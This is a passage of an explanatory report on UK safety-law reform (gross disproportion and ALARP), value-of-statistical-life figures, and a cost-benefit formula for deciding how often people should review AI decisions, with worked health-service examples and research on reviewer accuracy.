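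Fingleton supports the change partly by arguing that the United Kingdom is an outlier because other countries do not use gross disproportion. That claim is too strong for safety law in general, because workplace safety legislation in Australia and New Zealand includes a test of whether the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate to the risk". It is more plausible for radiation protection, where the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers to proportionate decisions.

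His most striking evidence concerns the bottom of the scale, where the factor is supposed to be 1. ONR started from a broadly acceptable risk of death of 1 in a million a year. It combined this with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation, however thinly spread, adds 5% to a person's risk of dying from cancer:

0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

People in the UK receive about 2.7 millisieverts a year on average, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. The figure of 0.02 marked the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, but Fingleton found that companies and regulators treated it as a target. In one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

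The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March, was more cautious about Recommendation 8. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers could tell what the phrase means in practice, but did not commit to abolishing it. It said it would consult by summer 2026, keep the existing level of protection for workers and the public under any option, and finalise the change by the end of the year. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they would clarify proportionality in the nuclear sector without reducing protections.

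If companies now do more than the law requires, a clear definition of gross disproportion could make safety cheaper without lowering the legal standard of protection. Protection would fall if the definition allowed companies to refuse measures that the law now requires. For example, a maximum factor of 3 for all public risks would remove measures that are required under a factor of 10 near the top of the tolerable band.

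The government also promised an expert panel to settle how the nuclear industry should apply the three bands of risk. Fingleton had wanted ministers to direct that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level count as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons why they should not. The government asked the panel to clarify what the industry must do about such risks, and said it would act further if that was not enough. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the assumption that even small doses carry some risk.

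### Where the reform stands

The panel was due to report by June 2026, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings on 27 July, when it put its revised safety principles out for consultation. ONR needed those findings before it could finish its risk framework. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged in September that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. Some of the promised clarifications, including those on the definition of risk, were more than 90 days late.

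In May the government announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. Ministers had disclosed very little about its content when 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, published *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026). The barristers thought the bill might have to amend the 1974 Act, or give ministers the power to amend it, to give the new definition a clear legal basis.

By September, when World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) appeared, Keir Starmer, who began the reform with Rachel Reeves, was no longer prime minister, and John Healey had replaced her as chancellor. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that in late November the government still aimed to complete the whole overhaul by the end of 2027. Until new legislation takes effect, duty-holders have to work with *Edwards* and the doubt Lord Mance cast on it.

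ONR has moved faster on its own principles. Its July draft, due in final form by the end of 2026, would replace the basic safety objective with a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. For people living near a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. Under the assumption ONR used before, the new level corresponds to a risk of death of 5 in a million a year, five times the old figure. The legal duty would not change, because ONR describes the levels as guidance for inspectors with no legal status. A company that ignored a cheap improvement when doses were already below 0.1 millisieverts could still be breaking the law, though an inspector would be unlikely to pursue it.

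### The case against the reform

The taskforce's evidence suggests that the legal test may not be the main cause of the cost. If companies rarely compare costs with benefits, a factor of 10 cannot explain many of their decisions. Fingleton also describes how the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued under the existing law for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. ONR accepts that some outcomes have been disproportionate, but attributes them to how companies and regulators interpreted the duty.

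Supporters of the reform reply that few companies challenge the regulator. Fingleton found that companies expect a dispute to cost more than the extra safety measure, and that newcomers fear for their reputation. A definition in law would give companies something to rely on. A witness told the UK Parliament that the reforms aim to make developers use cost-benefit analysis proportionately and to change the culture of the whole sector.

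The union Prospect represents both nuclear professionals and their regulators. Its response, *Time to stop talking and start acting*, points out that ministers want regulators to support growth, but low pay makes it hard for regulators to recruit and keep specialists. An inspector without the expertise to judge whether a measure is worthwhile may find it safer to ask for it, whatever the statute requires.

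The reform could also affect industries other than nuclear power. The government speaks of helping nuclear employers, but the 1974 Act covers almost every employer in Britain. 39 Essex Chambers warns that Recommendation 8, if enacted, could change the test for all high-hazard industries under the Act. Unless the drafters confined the new definition to nuclear sites, it would apply to the hospital too. The hospital might then stop checking its high-confidence letters because of a change intended to speed up the building of power stations. Because ministerial guidance is one of the six considerations, a later government could weaken the test further without amending the Act.

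### The American retreat from ALARA

The United States is abandoning a similar principle in radiation protection. "As low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) requires nuclear operators to keep doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. President Trump ordered a revision of the rules in May 2025, and in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop ALARA after some 50 years. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the health physicist Emily Caffrey, who called ALARA "a fair idea" that had in practice forced companies into ever stricter precautions because nobody agreed on what was reasonable. Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) objects that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public among the benefits of the change.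 Webb (2026) reports in *Radiation Protection* that unions and health groups are urging other governments not to follow. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, would rather modernise the principle than scrap it, and in November 2026 called for a simpler approach to very low doses, with precautions in proportion to the risk.

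## Where do value-of-life figures come from, and what are they now?

When a safety measure prevents deaths, most of its estimated benefit usually comes from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from some hazard, and that each would pay £20 to remove it. Together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is £2 million. In general,

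VSL = what each person would pay / the reduction in that person's risk.

Nobody knows in advance who would have died. With these odds, there is a 37% chance that the hazard would have killed nobody, a 37% chance of one death and a 26% chance of more. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* therefore defines the VSL as the value people place on avoiding the death of "an unidentified individual". Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that the VSL is not the value of a human life. Someone who pays £20 to avoid a tiny risk has not agreed to die for £2 million, and probably could not raise £2 million to escape certain death. The VSL is a price for small risks, so it cannot show how much to spend on rescuing a particular trapped miner.

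Suppose again that one wrong grade in 2,000 on the hospital's referral letters leads to a death. With a VSL of £2 million, deaths account for £1,000 of the £2,000 of harm from the average error. The other £1,000 must come from illness, pain and delay, which analysts value separately.

### Wages and surveys

Economists estimate the VSL either from what people do, mostly using wages, or from what people say they would do. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that safety already affects many private decisions, including which job to take and which product to buy.

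A wage study starts with a large sample of workers and the death rate in each worker's occupation or industry. The economist then estimates an equation such as

yearly pay = *a* + *b* × yearly risk of death + the effects of education, experience, region and so on.

The coefficient *b* is the VSL. If workers in otherwise similar jobs earn $900 a year more for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, *b* is 900 / 0.0001, or $9 million.

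The estimate is weak because the jobs being compared may differ in more than risk. Dangerous jobs are often also noisy, dirty or far from home, and if the data leave these features out, *b* includes the extra pay for them. Workers may also misjudge the risk, in which case their pay reflects the risk they perceive rather than the real one. People who mind danger least are more likely to take dangerous work, and the data do not include retired people or children.

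Surveys can cover anyone and any kind of risk. In the simplest version, the interviewer describes a small reduction in the risk of death and asks what the respondent would pay for it. British researchers found in the 1990s that people often offered about the same sum for a small reduction as for one several times larger. When they do, the implied VSL depends mainly on the size of the reduction the interviewer describes.

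The same researchers tried to solve this by splitting the question into easier parts. Carthy and colleagues (1999), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, used what they called a chained method:

1. The interviewer describes a road injury that is painful but not fatal. The respondent says how much they would pay for an immediate cure, and how much compensation would make up for having the injury. From the two answers, the researchers work out the value of avoiding a small risk of that injury.
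2. The respondent then imagines having the injury and being offered a treatment that will either succeed or kill them. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the respondent finds it hard to choose between the treatment and the injury.
3. The researchers use the second answer to convert the value of the injury into the value of a death.

To take invented figures, suppose a respondent values preventing an injury at £20,000 and would accept at most a 1% chance of death to be rid of it. Death is then 100 times as bad as the injury, so the VSL is 100 × £20,000 = £2 million. Respondents don't have to price a 1 in 100,000 risk with this method, but they still have to distinguish between two small chances of dying. The VSL is inversely proportional to the chance they accept, so an answer of 0.5% would have doubled it to £4 million.

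### The figures in force

| Source | Value of preventing one death | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's checklist | £1.34 million, doubled for cancer | 2003 |
| British transport department | a little over £2 million | early 2020s |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million | 2006 |
| OECD, for its member countries | $7.1 million | 2022 |
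| OECD, for the EU | $8.4 million | 2022 |
| OECD, for the United States | $8.5 million | 2022 |

These figures are official values, except for the OECD's, which are recommendations for governments to adapt. The American health department also uses a central value of more than $10 million.

Much of the evidence behind the official values is old. The American transport value comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department last revised in March 2026. The department settled its method in 2013 and has since adjusted the value only for prices and real incomes. Those adjustments raised it from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, an increase of 56%.

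Britain's road, rail and workplace values are closely related. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the transport department used the same figure, £1.14 million in 2000 prices, for deaths on the roads and on the railways (Hansard, 2002). HSE took its own figure partly from the transport department's road casualty values. The rail safety body RSSB maintains a figure for train companies and its other members to use in safety decisions, and revised it during 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.

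Unlike the others, HSE's checklist still gives 2003 prices. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* shows how out of date the checklist's prices for injuries and illness are. HSE wrote the analysis for proposed changes to RIDDOR, the regulations that make employers report serious accidents and work-related diseases.

| Harm | Checklist, 2003 prices | RIDDOR analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Injury that permanently disables a person or ends their working life | £207,200 | £484,000 |
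| Illness with the same result | £193,100 | £470,000 |
| Serious injury, or one causing seven or more days off work | £20,500 | £46,000 |

The definitions do not match exactly. For example, the checklist describes a permanent injury by its pain and lasting restrictions, whereas the newer analysis counts people who never return to work. Inflation explains much of the difference. The price index HSE uses in the RIDDOR analysis rose 38.6% between 2012 and 2024, which alone would raise the checklist's figure for a permanent injury from £207,200 to about £287,000. Inflation from 2003 to 2012 would raise it further.

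The RIDDOR analysis contains no value for a death. Raising the checklist's £1,336,800 by the same 38.6% gives £1.85 million, and adding the earlier inflation brings it above £2 million, close to the transport department's figure. In HSE's chemical plant example, the benefit of preventing the deaths would rise from £6,684 to at least £9,260.

A duty-holder who compares costs at today's prices with benefits at 2003 prices biases the result against safety. If the hospital counted nurses' wages at 2024 rates and deaths at the checklist value, a disproportion factor of 3 would work like a factor of 2.2 or less. An inspector could reasonably reject that calculation.

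### Why is the American figure so much higher?

At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the American transport value is about £10.9 million, roughly five times the British one. Americans' higher incomes, which let them pay more for safety, explain only part of the gap. Income per head in the United States is about one and a half times the British level. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the same study, recommends assuming that the VSL rises in proportion to income. Adjusting the American value for income this way gives about £7.3 million, still more than three times the British value. For comparisons among rich countries, the OECD also suggests testing a weaker link with income, which would explain even less of the gap.

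The OECD found no significant difference overall between values based on wages and values based on surveys. Method therefore may not explain the gap between American and British figures, even though American agencies rely heavily on wages and Britain relies on a survey. The OECD's values for the EU and the US are almost equal, although Americans earn considerably more.

HSE's British figure includes lost output and medical costs as well as the human cost of a death. The OECD's figure excludes treatment costs, which the OECD tells analysts to add separately. The gap between the two would therefore be slightly wider in a like-for-like comparison.

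The most likely remaining causes are the British survey, which used an unusual chained method, and the long period in which officials updated its result without measuring it again. The OECD's estimates show how much new evidence can change the figure. Its 2012 study, adjusted for inflation and income growth, would imply $4.6 million for its member countries in 2022. The new study, which used different data and better statistical methods, estimated $7.1 million. British income per head is close to the OECD average, so the OECD's scaling rule would give Britain a value of around $7 million, or £5.5 million. That is more than twice the official figure, and using it would raise any review floor calculated from the value of life by the same proportion.

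In May 2026 the Department for Transport's *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) reported that a cross-government scoping study had found the British government's values of life and health "in need of updating". The department will work with other departments and academics to commission research that will re-estimate the value of a prevented fatality and the value of a year of life. Until that research is finished, British analysts will keep adjusting the old figure.

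### Do wage studies publish only the high results?

A wage study can produce a VSL of zero or less if workers in dangerous jobs earn no more than others. Few economists believe such a result, so an author may leave it out or try another version of the equation, and a journal may reject it. This selection raises the average published estimate, even if each one was calculated honestly.

Selection also produces a pattern in the published estimates. Estimates from small or noisy samples vary widely, so selection removes many of the low ones and keeps the high ones. Estimates from large samples vary less, so it removes fewer of them. If the noisier studies report higher VSLs on average, selection is a likely cause. Economists can then plot the estimates against their margins of error and work out the expected result of a study with no error.

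Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, corrected two datasets for selection bias. One contained every estimate that the studies reported, and the other only the estimate judged best in each study. Both showed statistically significant bias, and it was much greater among the "best" estimates. A reviewer who picks one estimate from each study to keep the data manageable adds a second round of selection. With every estimate included, the corrected average was $8.1 million.

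This correction is important, but the corrected American estimates are still higher than the British figure. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* draws on earlier reviews that adjust for selective publication, and uses $9.6 million as its American base value. The US Department of Transportation used the same number for 2015. The article proposes that countries without reliable data of their own start from this value and adjust it for income. The OECD now recommends starting from its own international estimates.

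Spencer Banzhaf's *The Value of Statistical Life* (2022) combines several competing reviews of the evidence into one distribution. Its 90% interval runs from about $2.4 million to more than $11 million, so an agency can defend a wide range of values by choosing the review it prefers. Analysts can test how the result changes with the weight given to each review, but errors that the reviews share remain.

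The OECD tried to reduce the problem by gathering more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. It based its recommendations on about 2,400 of them, dating from 2009 to 2023. It also removed extreme values and gave more weight to precise estimates, which limits the influence of noisy studies with high results but can't make up for results that nobody published.

The VSL also depends on whether it is based on average or median income. A few people with high incomes raise the average, so the OECD also estimates a VSL for the household with the median income. This is about 14% lower than the average-based figure for OECD members as a whole and 20% lower for the United States. Using median income, the EU's VSL is about $7.4 million, higher than the US figure of $6.8 million.

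### The dispute over the British survey

The British survey had 167 respondents. In *Testing the Validity of the "Value of a Prevented Fatality" (VPF) Used to Assess UK Safety Measures* (2015), Philip Thomas and G. J. Vaughan argued that this sample was too small to support a number on which the whole country's safety spending depends, and that the chained method was unsound. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, two of the economists behind the survey, rejected the criticism in the same journal.

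A small sample makes the average unstable, though it does not by itself push the estimate up or down. Suppose 166 respondents each have a VSL of £2 million and one gives answers that imply £200 million. The average is then about £3.2 million. Researchers have to decide whether that person misunderstood the question or really is that cautious, and their decision can move the national figure by more than half. With a sample of several thousand, one such person would barely change the average.

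The government's 1994 figure of £0.75 million for a road death predates the survey, so discrediting the survey would not prove that the British value was arbitrary. It would, however, remove the main modern evidence for that value, and the department's decision to commission new research suggests that few people want to rely on the old survey for much longer.

Thomas's alternative is the J-value, where J stands for judgement. It replaces the survey with data on income and life expectancy. The starting point is an index of the quality of life,

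*Q* = *G*<sup>*q*</sup> × *X*,

where *G* is average income per person, *X* is average remaining life expectancy and *q* is a number below 1 that measures how much people care about extra income compared with extra life. A safety measure raises *X* but costs money, which lowers *G*. The most that society should pay is the sum that leaves *Q* unchanged. For small changes, that is

maximum yearly cost per person = (*G* / *q*) × (gain in *X* / *X*).

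J is the measure's actual cost divided by this maximum. If J is below 1, the measure is worth its cost, and if J is above 1, the cost exceeds the benefit.

For example, take an income of £36,000, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a *q* of 0.2. A measure that adds 0.004 years of life, or about a day and a half, raises life expectancy by 1 part in 10,000. The maximum cost is

(£36,000 / 0.2) × 0.0001 = £18 per person a year.

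If the measure costs £9, J is 0.5 and society should adopt it.

The J-value uses data on income and life expectancy that anyone can check, and nobody has to answer strange questions about fatal treatments. But the result depends heavily on *q*. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the maximum would double to £36. Analysts have to infer *q* from behaviour, such as how people trade income for free time, which brings back some of the uncertainty the method was meant to avoid. The formula also assumes that everyone makes the trade in the same way. Because it counts years of life, it places a higher value on protecting young people than on protecting old people, unlike the VSL in its usual form.

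British officials have not switched approaches, but the planned research will at least let them compare one based on deaths with one based on years of life.

### The American decision to stop pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5), which are small enough to enter deep into the lungs. The agency announced the change in its 12 January economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The rule followed on 15 January (Arnold & Porter, *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026).

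EPA (2026) gave three main reasons. Its earlier analyses had offered single best estimates, which in its view gave the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although a ton released near a city harms more people than a ton released in a desert, and air chemistry also varies by place. It also considered the effects of pollution less certain where the air is already fairly clean. The agency wants to investigate whether benefits at pollution levels below the national air quality standards should count the same as those above them. Until it trusts its modelling, it will report changes in emissions in tons.

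As a result, the turbine analysis gives savings in dollars and emissions in tons, so a reader cannot tell whether the rule as a whole makes people better off. EPA estimates that the rule will save industry between $1 million and $12.4 million a year, depending on how it discounts future sums and how many efficient turbines companies build. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, would be 41 to 88 tons higher than under the old rule in 2027 and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032.

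Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, dispute each of EPA's reasons. They point out that the agency has published ranges and probability distributions for decades, and that scientific review panels supported its methods. The costs of regulation are uncertain too, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply than predicted, yet EPA still states them in dollars. The national air standards are policy decisions, and almost all the experts EPA consulted found no safe level of fine particles. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that leaving out deaths creates a strong bias towards rules that are too weak.

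EPA estimated in 2024 that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Dividing the benefits by the deaths gives about $10 million per death, roughly equal to an American VSL.

The change also has defenders. Bracewell (2026), a law firm whose partner Jeff Holmstead once ran EPA's air office, reports that business groups have long complained that the agency uses the benefits of reducing fine particles to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that a benefit counts even if it wasn't the rule's purpose. For example, the American speed limit of 55 miles an hour, introduced in 1974 to save fuel, also prevented road deaths.

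An EPA spokesperson told Carrier Management (2026) that not monetising a health effect does not mean ignoring it. That is true in principle, because officials can read a description of the harm and give it weight, but the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, expects the agency to disregard such effects in practice. The courts may not settle the matter because, according to Holmstead, EPA must consider both costs and benefits but no enforceable rule governs how it does so (Bracewell, 2026).

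EPA's best argument is its criticism of national averages per ton, which supports using local models or wider ranges but not dropping the benefit while keeping the cost. The OECD's study adds that a government that refuses to price a risk of death still does so implicitly whenever it decides how much to spend on reducing it. These implicit prices can vary greatly between decisions, and nobody can check them.

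The decision is not an American rejection of the VSL. EPA lists the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its objections concern how many deaths pollution causes. Two months later, the US Department of Transportation raised its own VSL.

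## How would the benchmarks set a minimum rate of review?

The gross disproportion test and the VSL combine into a formula for deciding whether an operator must review a decision. Besides the disproportion factor *k*, the formula uses five quantities:

- *c*, the cost of one review
- *p*, the chance that the AI's decision is wrong
- *d*, the detection rate
- *h*, the chance that an uncorrected error kills someone
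- *V*, the VSL

A review averts a death only if the AI is wrong, the reviewer corrects the error, and the error would have killed someone. The chance of all three is *p* × *d* × *h*, so the expected benefit of a review is *p* × *d* × *h* × *V*. A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if it costs more than *k* times its benefit. It must therefore review the decision whenever

*c* ≤ *k* × *p* × *d* × *h* × *V*.

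Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* × *h* gives

*c* / (*p* × *d* × *h*) ≤ *k* × *V*.

The left-hand side is the cost per death averted. With *k* = 1, the condition is the Learned Hand rule of American negligence law, under which a careful person takes any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

Safety engineers already use the second version. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a set of slides by an HSE inspector, describes how the oil company BP applied it in the 1990s. BP took the yearly cost of a measure, subtracted the losses it expected to avoid, and divided the result by the number of deaths averted per year. It considered a measure worthwhile below $1 million per death averted and not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between those figures, it looked at other issues.

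The formula counts only deaths. For errors that also injure people or make them ill, an operator can replace *h* × *V* with the money value of all the harm an average error causes, such as the £2,000 in the hospital example.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a health service uses an AI system to sort 1,000,000 requests for urgent care a year into those from patients who need a doctor today and those from patients who can wait. The system makes 500 errors in those requests. Each review costs £12, reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see, 2% of uncorrected errors lead to a death, and the VSL is £2 million.

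Reviewing every request would cost £12 million. Reviewers would correct 200 errors, of which 2%, or 4, would have killed someone, so each death averted would cost £3 million. The service could refuse to review if *k* = 1, which sets the limit at £2 million, but would have to review everything if *k* = 2, which raises the limit to £4 million.

This calculation treats all requests alike. Suppose the AI system's confidence scores let the service pick out the riskiest tenth of requests, and that these contain 300 of the 500 errors.

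| | All requests | Riskiest tenth | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| AI errors | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Cost of reviewing them all | £12 million | £1.2 million | £10.8 million |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Deaths averted | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Cost per death averted | £3 million | £0.5 million | £6.75 million |
| Benefit of one review | £8 | £48 | £3.56 |

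The average of £3 million is misleading at both values of *k*. If it relied on the average, the service would not have to review anything with *k* = 1, even though reviewing the riskiest tenth averts deaths for a quarter of the VSL each. With *k* = 2, it would have to review everything, even though 90% of the money would go on averting deaths at £6.75 million each, above the £4 million limit. The service should apply the formula to each group separately, as the Coal Board in *Edwards* should have worked out which roadways were dangerous enough to need supports.

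Applied this way, the formula gives a review floor of 10% at *k* = 1. The floor stays at 10% until *k* reaches 3.375 (£6.75 million divided by the British VSL of £2 million), then jumps to 100%. Raising the VSL to £10 million, close to the American transport value, has the same effect as multiplying *k* by five, so the floor is 100% even at *k* = 1.

The floor jumps only because the example has two groups. If the service sorted requests more finely, the floor would rise gradually with *k*. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) finds that each extra check adds less value than the last, which favours targeted checks over universal ones. It also warns that poor risk estimates send the checks to the wrong cases.

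The service could not rely on a narrow result to satisfy an inspector, because the inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. According to a 2004 draft of HSE's cost-benefit checklist, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable, unless the duty-holder has used the cautious end of the range. With *k* = 2, the limit for a low-risk request is £7.11, and the £12 cost is only 1.7 times that. The service would need better estimates before it could safely leave those requests unread.

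### Which cases should come first?

Under the formula, the service should start with the requests where *p* × *d* × *h* is largest relative to *c*, not simply those with the highest chance of error. Some requests are so vague that the AI system often misjudges them, but a reviewer who reads the same few words may do no better, in which case reviewing them would avert few deaths. Phoning the patient might avert more deaths but would cost more.

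*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument for the answers of language models. It ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix them, how much harm they might do and what the check would cost. With a budget to review 20% of the answers, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure at a range of budgets, but this result depends on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

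*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes a related score for a fixed review budget. The score predicts how a reviewer might respond to a case and how much that response would improve the final decision. A reviewer may know something the AI system does not, but that knowledge does not improve the decision if a patient would get the same appointment anyway.

### When reviewers spoil correct decisions

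Wrongful overrides can make the benefit of review negative. Let *w* be the share of correct AI decisions that reviewers turn into wrong ones, and suppose that a spoiled decision is as dangerous as an AI error. The rule becomes

*c* ≤ *k* × [*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *w*] × *h* × *V*.

Suppose reviewers spoil 1 in 10,000 correct decisions. In the low-risk group, a review still gains £3.56 from corrected errors, but it now loses

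(1 − 200/900,000) × 0.0001 × 0.02 × £2 million ≈ £4.00

from spoiled decisions. Over a year, reviewers correct 80 errors and create 90. The number of errors rises from 200 to 210, and the expected number of deaths rises by 0.2. No disproportion factor can justify this review, because the quantity that *k* multiplies is negative.

Reviewing the riskiest tenth is still worthwhile. Reviewers correct 120 errors there and create about 10, so a £12 review has a net benefit of about £44.

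Averages are even more misleading when the calculation includes wrongful overrides. Across all requests, reviewers correct 200 errors and create about 100, so review averts 2 deaths at a cost of about £6 million each. With a VSL of £10 million, a regulator who looked only at that average would order the service to review everything, including 900,000 requests for which review increases the risk.

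Solving the rule for *p* gives the chance of error above which the service must review a request:

*p* ≥ [*c* / (*k* × *h* × *V*) + *w*] / (*d* + *w*).

The table applies this to the example, where the low-risk requests have an error rate of 1 in 4,500. It stops at a factor of 30 because Rushton says disproportion factors rarely exceed about 30.

| *k* | Threshold without wrongful overrides | Threshold with 1 in 10,000 correct decisions spoiled |
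|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,333 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 13,333 | about 1 in 3,080 |
| 30 | 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 3,640 |

Reviewers sometimes override correct decisions, so however large *k* is, the threshold never falls below about 1 in 4,000, the error rate at which reviewers create as many errors as they correct. Without these wrongful overrides, a large enough *k* would require review of almost any decision.

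*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar threshold for AI systems that read financial documents. If *q* is the chance that the system has read an entry correctly, *r* the chance that the entry is wrong after review, and *L* the loss from an error, review is worthwhile when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with *k* = 1. Because the loss, the cost and the reviewers' error rate vary between entries, no single confidence threshold suits them all. A regulator who told every operator to review decisions below 95% confidence would require too much review in some places and too little in others.

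Assuming that all errors do equal harm overstates the harm from some overrides. A reviewer who moves a patient from "can wait" to "today" uses up an appointment but seldom endangers that patient. The service should therefore estimate the harm from overrides that raise urgency separately from the harm from those that lower it. If its reviewers' mistakes almost always raise urgency, reviewing low-risk requests may still reduce deaths.

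### Do people really do worse than a confident AI system?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that they did in a fact-checking experiment. In the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. They could search the web and saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

When the estimate was close to 50%, people judged 62% of the statements correctly, whereas the AI system alone would have got half right. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept the AI system's answer.

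In a second round with new participants, accuracy was 72.3% when people saw the AI system's estimate and decided every statement themselves. It rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. The participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own knowledge. Correcting it would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1.

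Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with a better AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026.

| Who decides, with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI system alone | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI estimate | 83.0% |
| People decide the 13.9% of cases where they are likely to do better | 86.7% |

On these predictions, requiring human review of every decision would make the decisions less accurate. The predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The participants were also members of the public who took about 45 seconds over each statement, and doctors reading requests for care might override the AI system less often or with better reason. But earlier research by Agarwal and others found that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, though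 out of distrust rather than overconfidence.

Simulations also show that the result depends on how good the reviewers are. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, the system was right 92.7% of the time without review. Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer with 90% accuracy reduced this to 91.3%, while a reviewer with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025) simulated complex tasks and found that a person and a machine together can do worse than either alone if combining them doesn't improve performance enough to cover its costs. A regulator therefore can't assume that a qualified reviewer makes the decisions safer. The operator has to measure both the detection rate and the rate of wrongful overrides.

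### Why better AI makes review less effective

The formula treats *c* and *d* as fixed, but both may change as the AI system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that professional inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Suppose a new version of the health service's AI system makes half as many errors, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 40% to 30% because they seldom see an error. The benefit of a review then falls by 62.5% rather than by 50%.

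Paying reviewers for accuracy does little to solve this. Suppose that a careful check takes effort for which a reviewer wants an extra £1, and that the service pays a bonus whenever the final decision is right. In the low-risk group, a careful check raises the chance of a right decision by

0.4 × 1/4,500 = 1/11,250.

The bonus would have to be £11,250 per decision to make the effort worthwhile, and the service would pay it for almost every decision, including the many that the AI system got right unaided. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI system's error rate approaches zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes related research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI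 contracting paradox.

The service could instead plant known errors among the requests and pay reviewers for each one they find. This would keep reviewers alert and measure the detection rate, but every planted request adds to the cost of review.

The duty holder might also do better to spend the money on a more accurate AI system, an option the ALARP test would require it to consider. Halving the 500 errors would prevent 5 deaths a year, compared with 4 if reviewers checked everything, and would cause no wrongful overrides. In a small test in *Counting the Bandages*, a weaker AI model with an AI reviewer checking its drafts cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors escaped in either case. With human reviewers, the gap would probably have been larger, since they are slower and more expensive.

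### When does a factor above 1 make society better off?

Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, examine the apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two approaches agree if the operator's estimates are too low by the right amount.

Let *B* be the operator's estimate of the harm that a review prevents, and suppose the true figure is *b* times as large. Society gains from the review if *c* ≤ *b* × *B*, and the law requires it if *c* ≤ *k* × *B*. When *k* = *b*, the law therefore requires exactly the reviews that society gains from.

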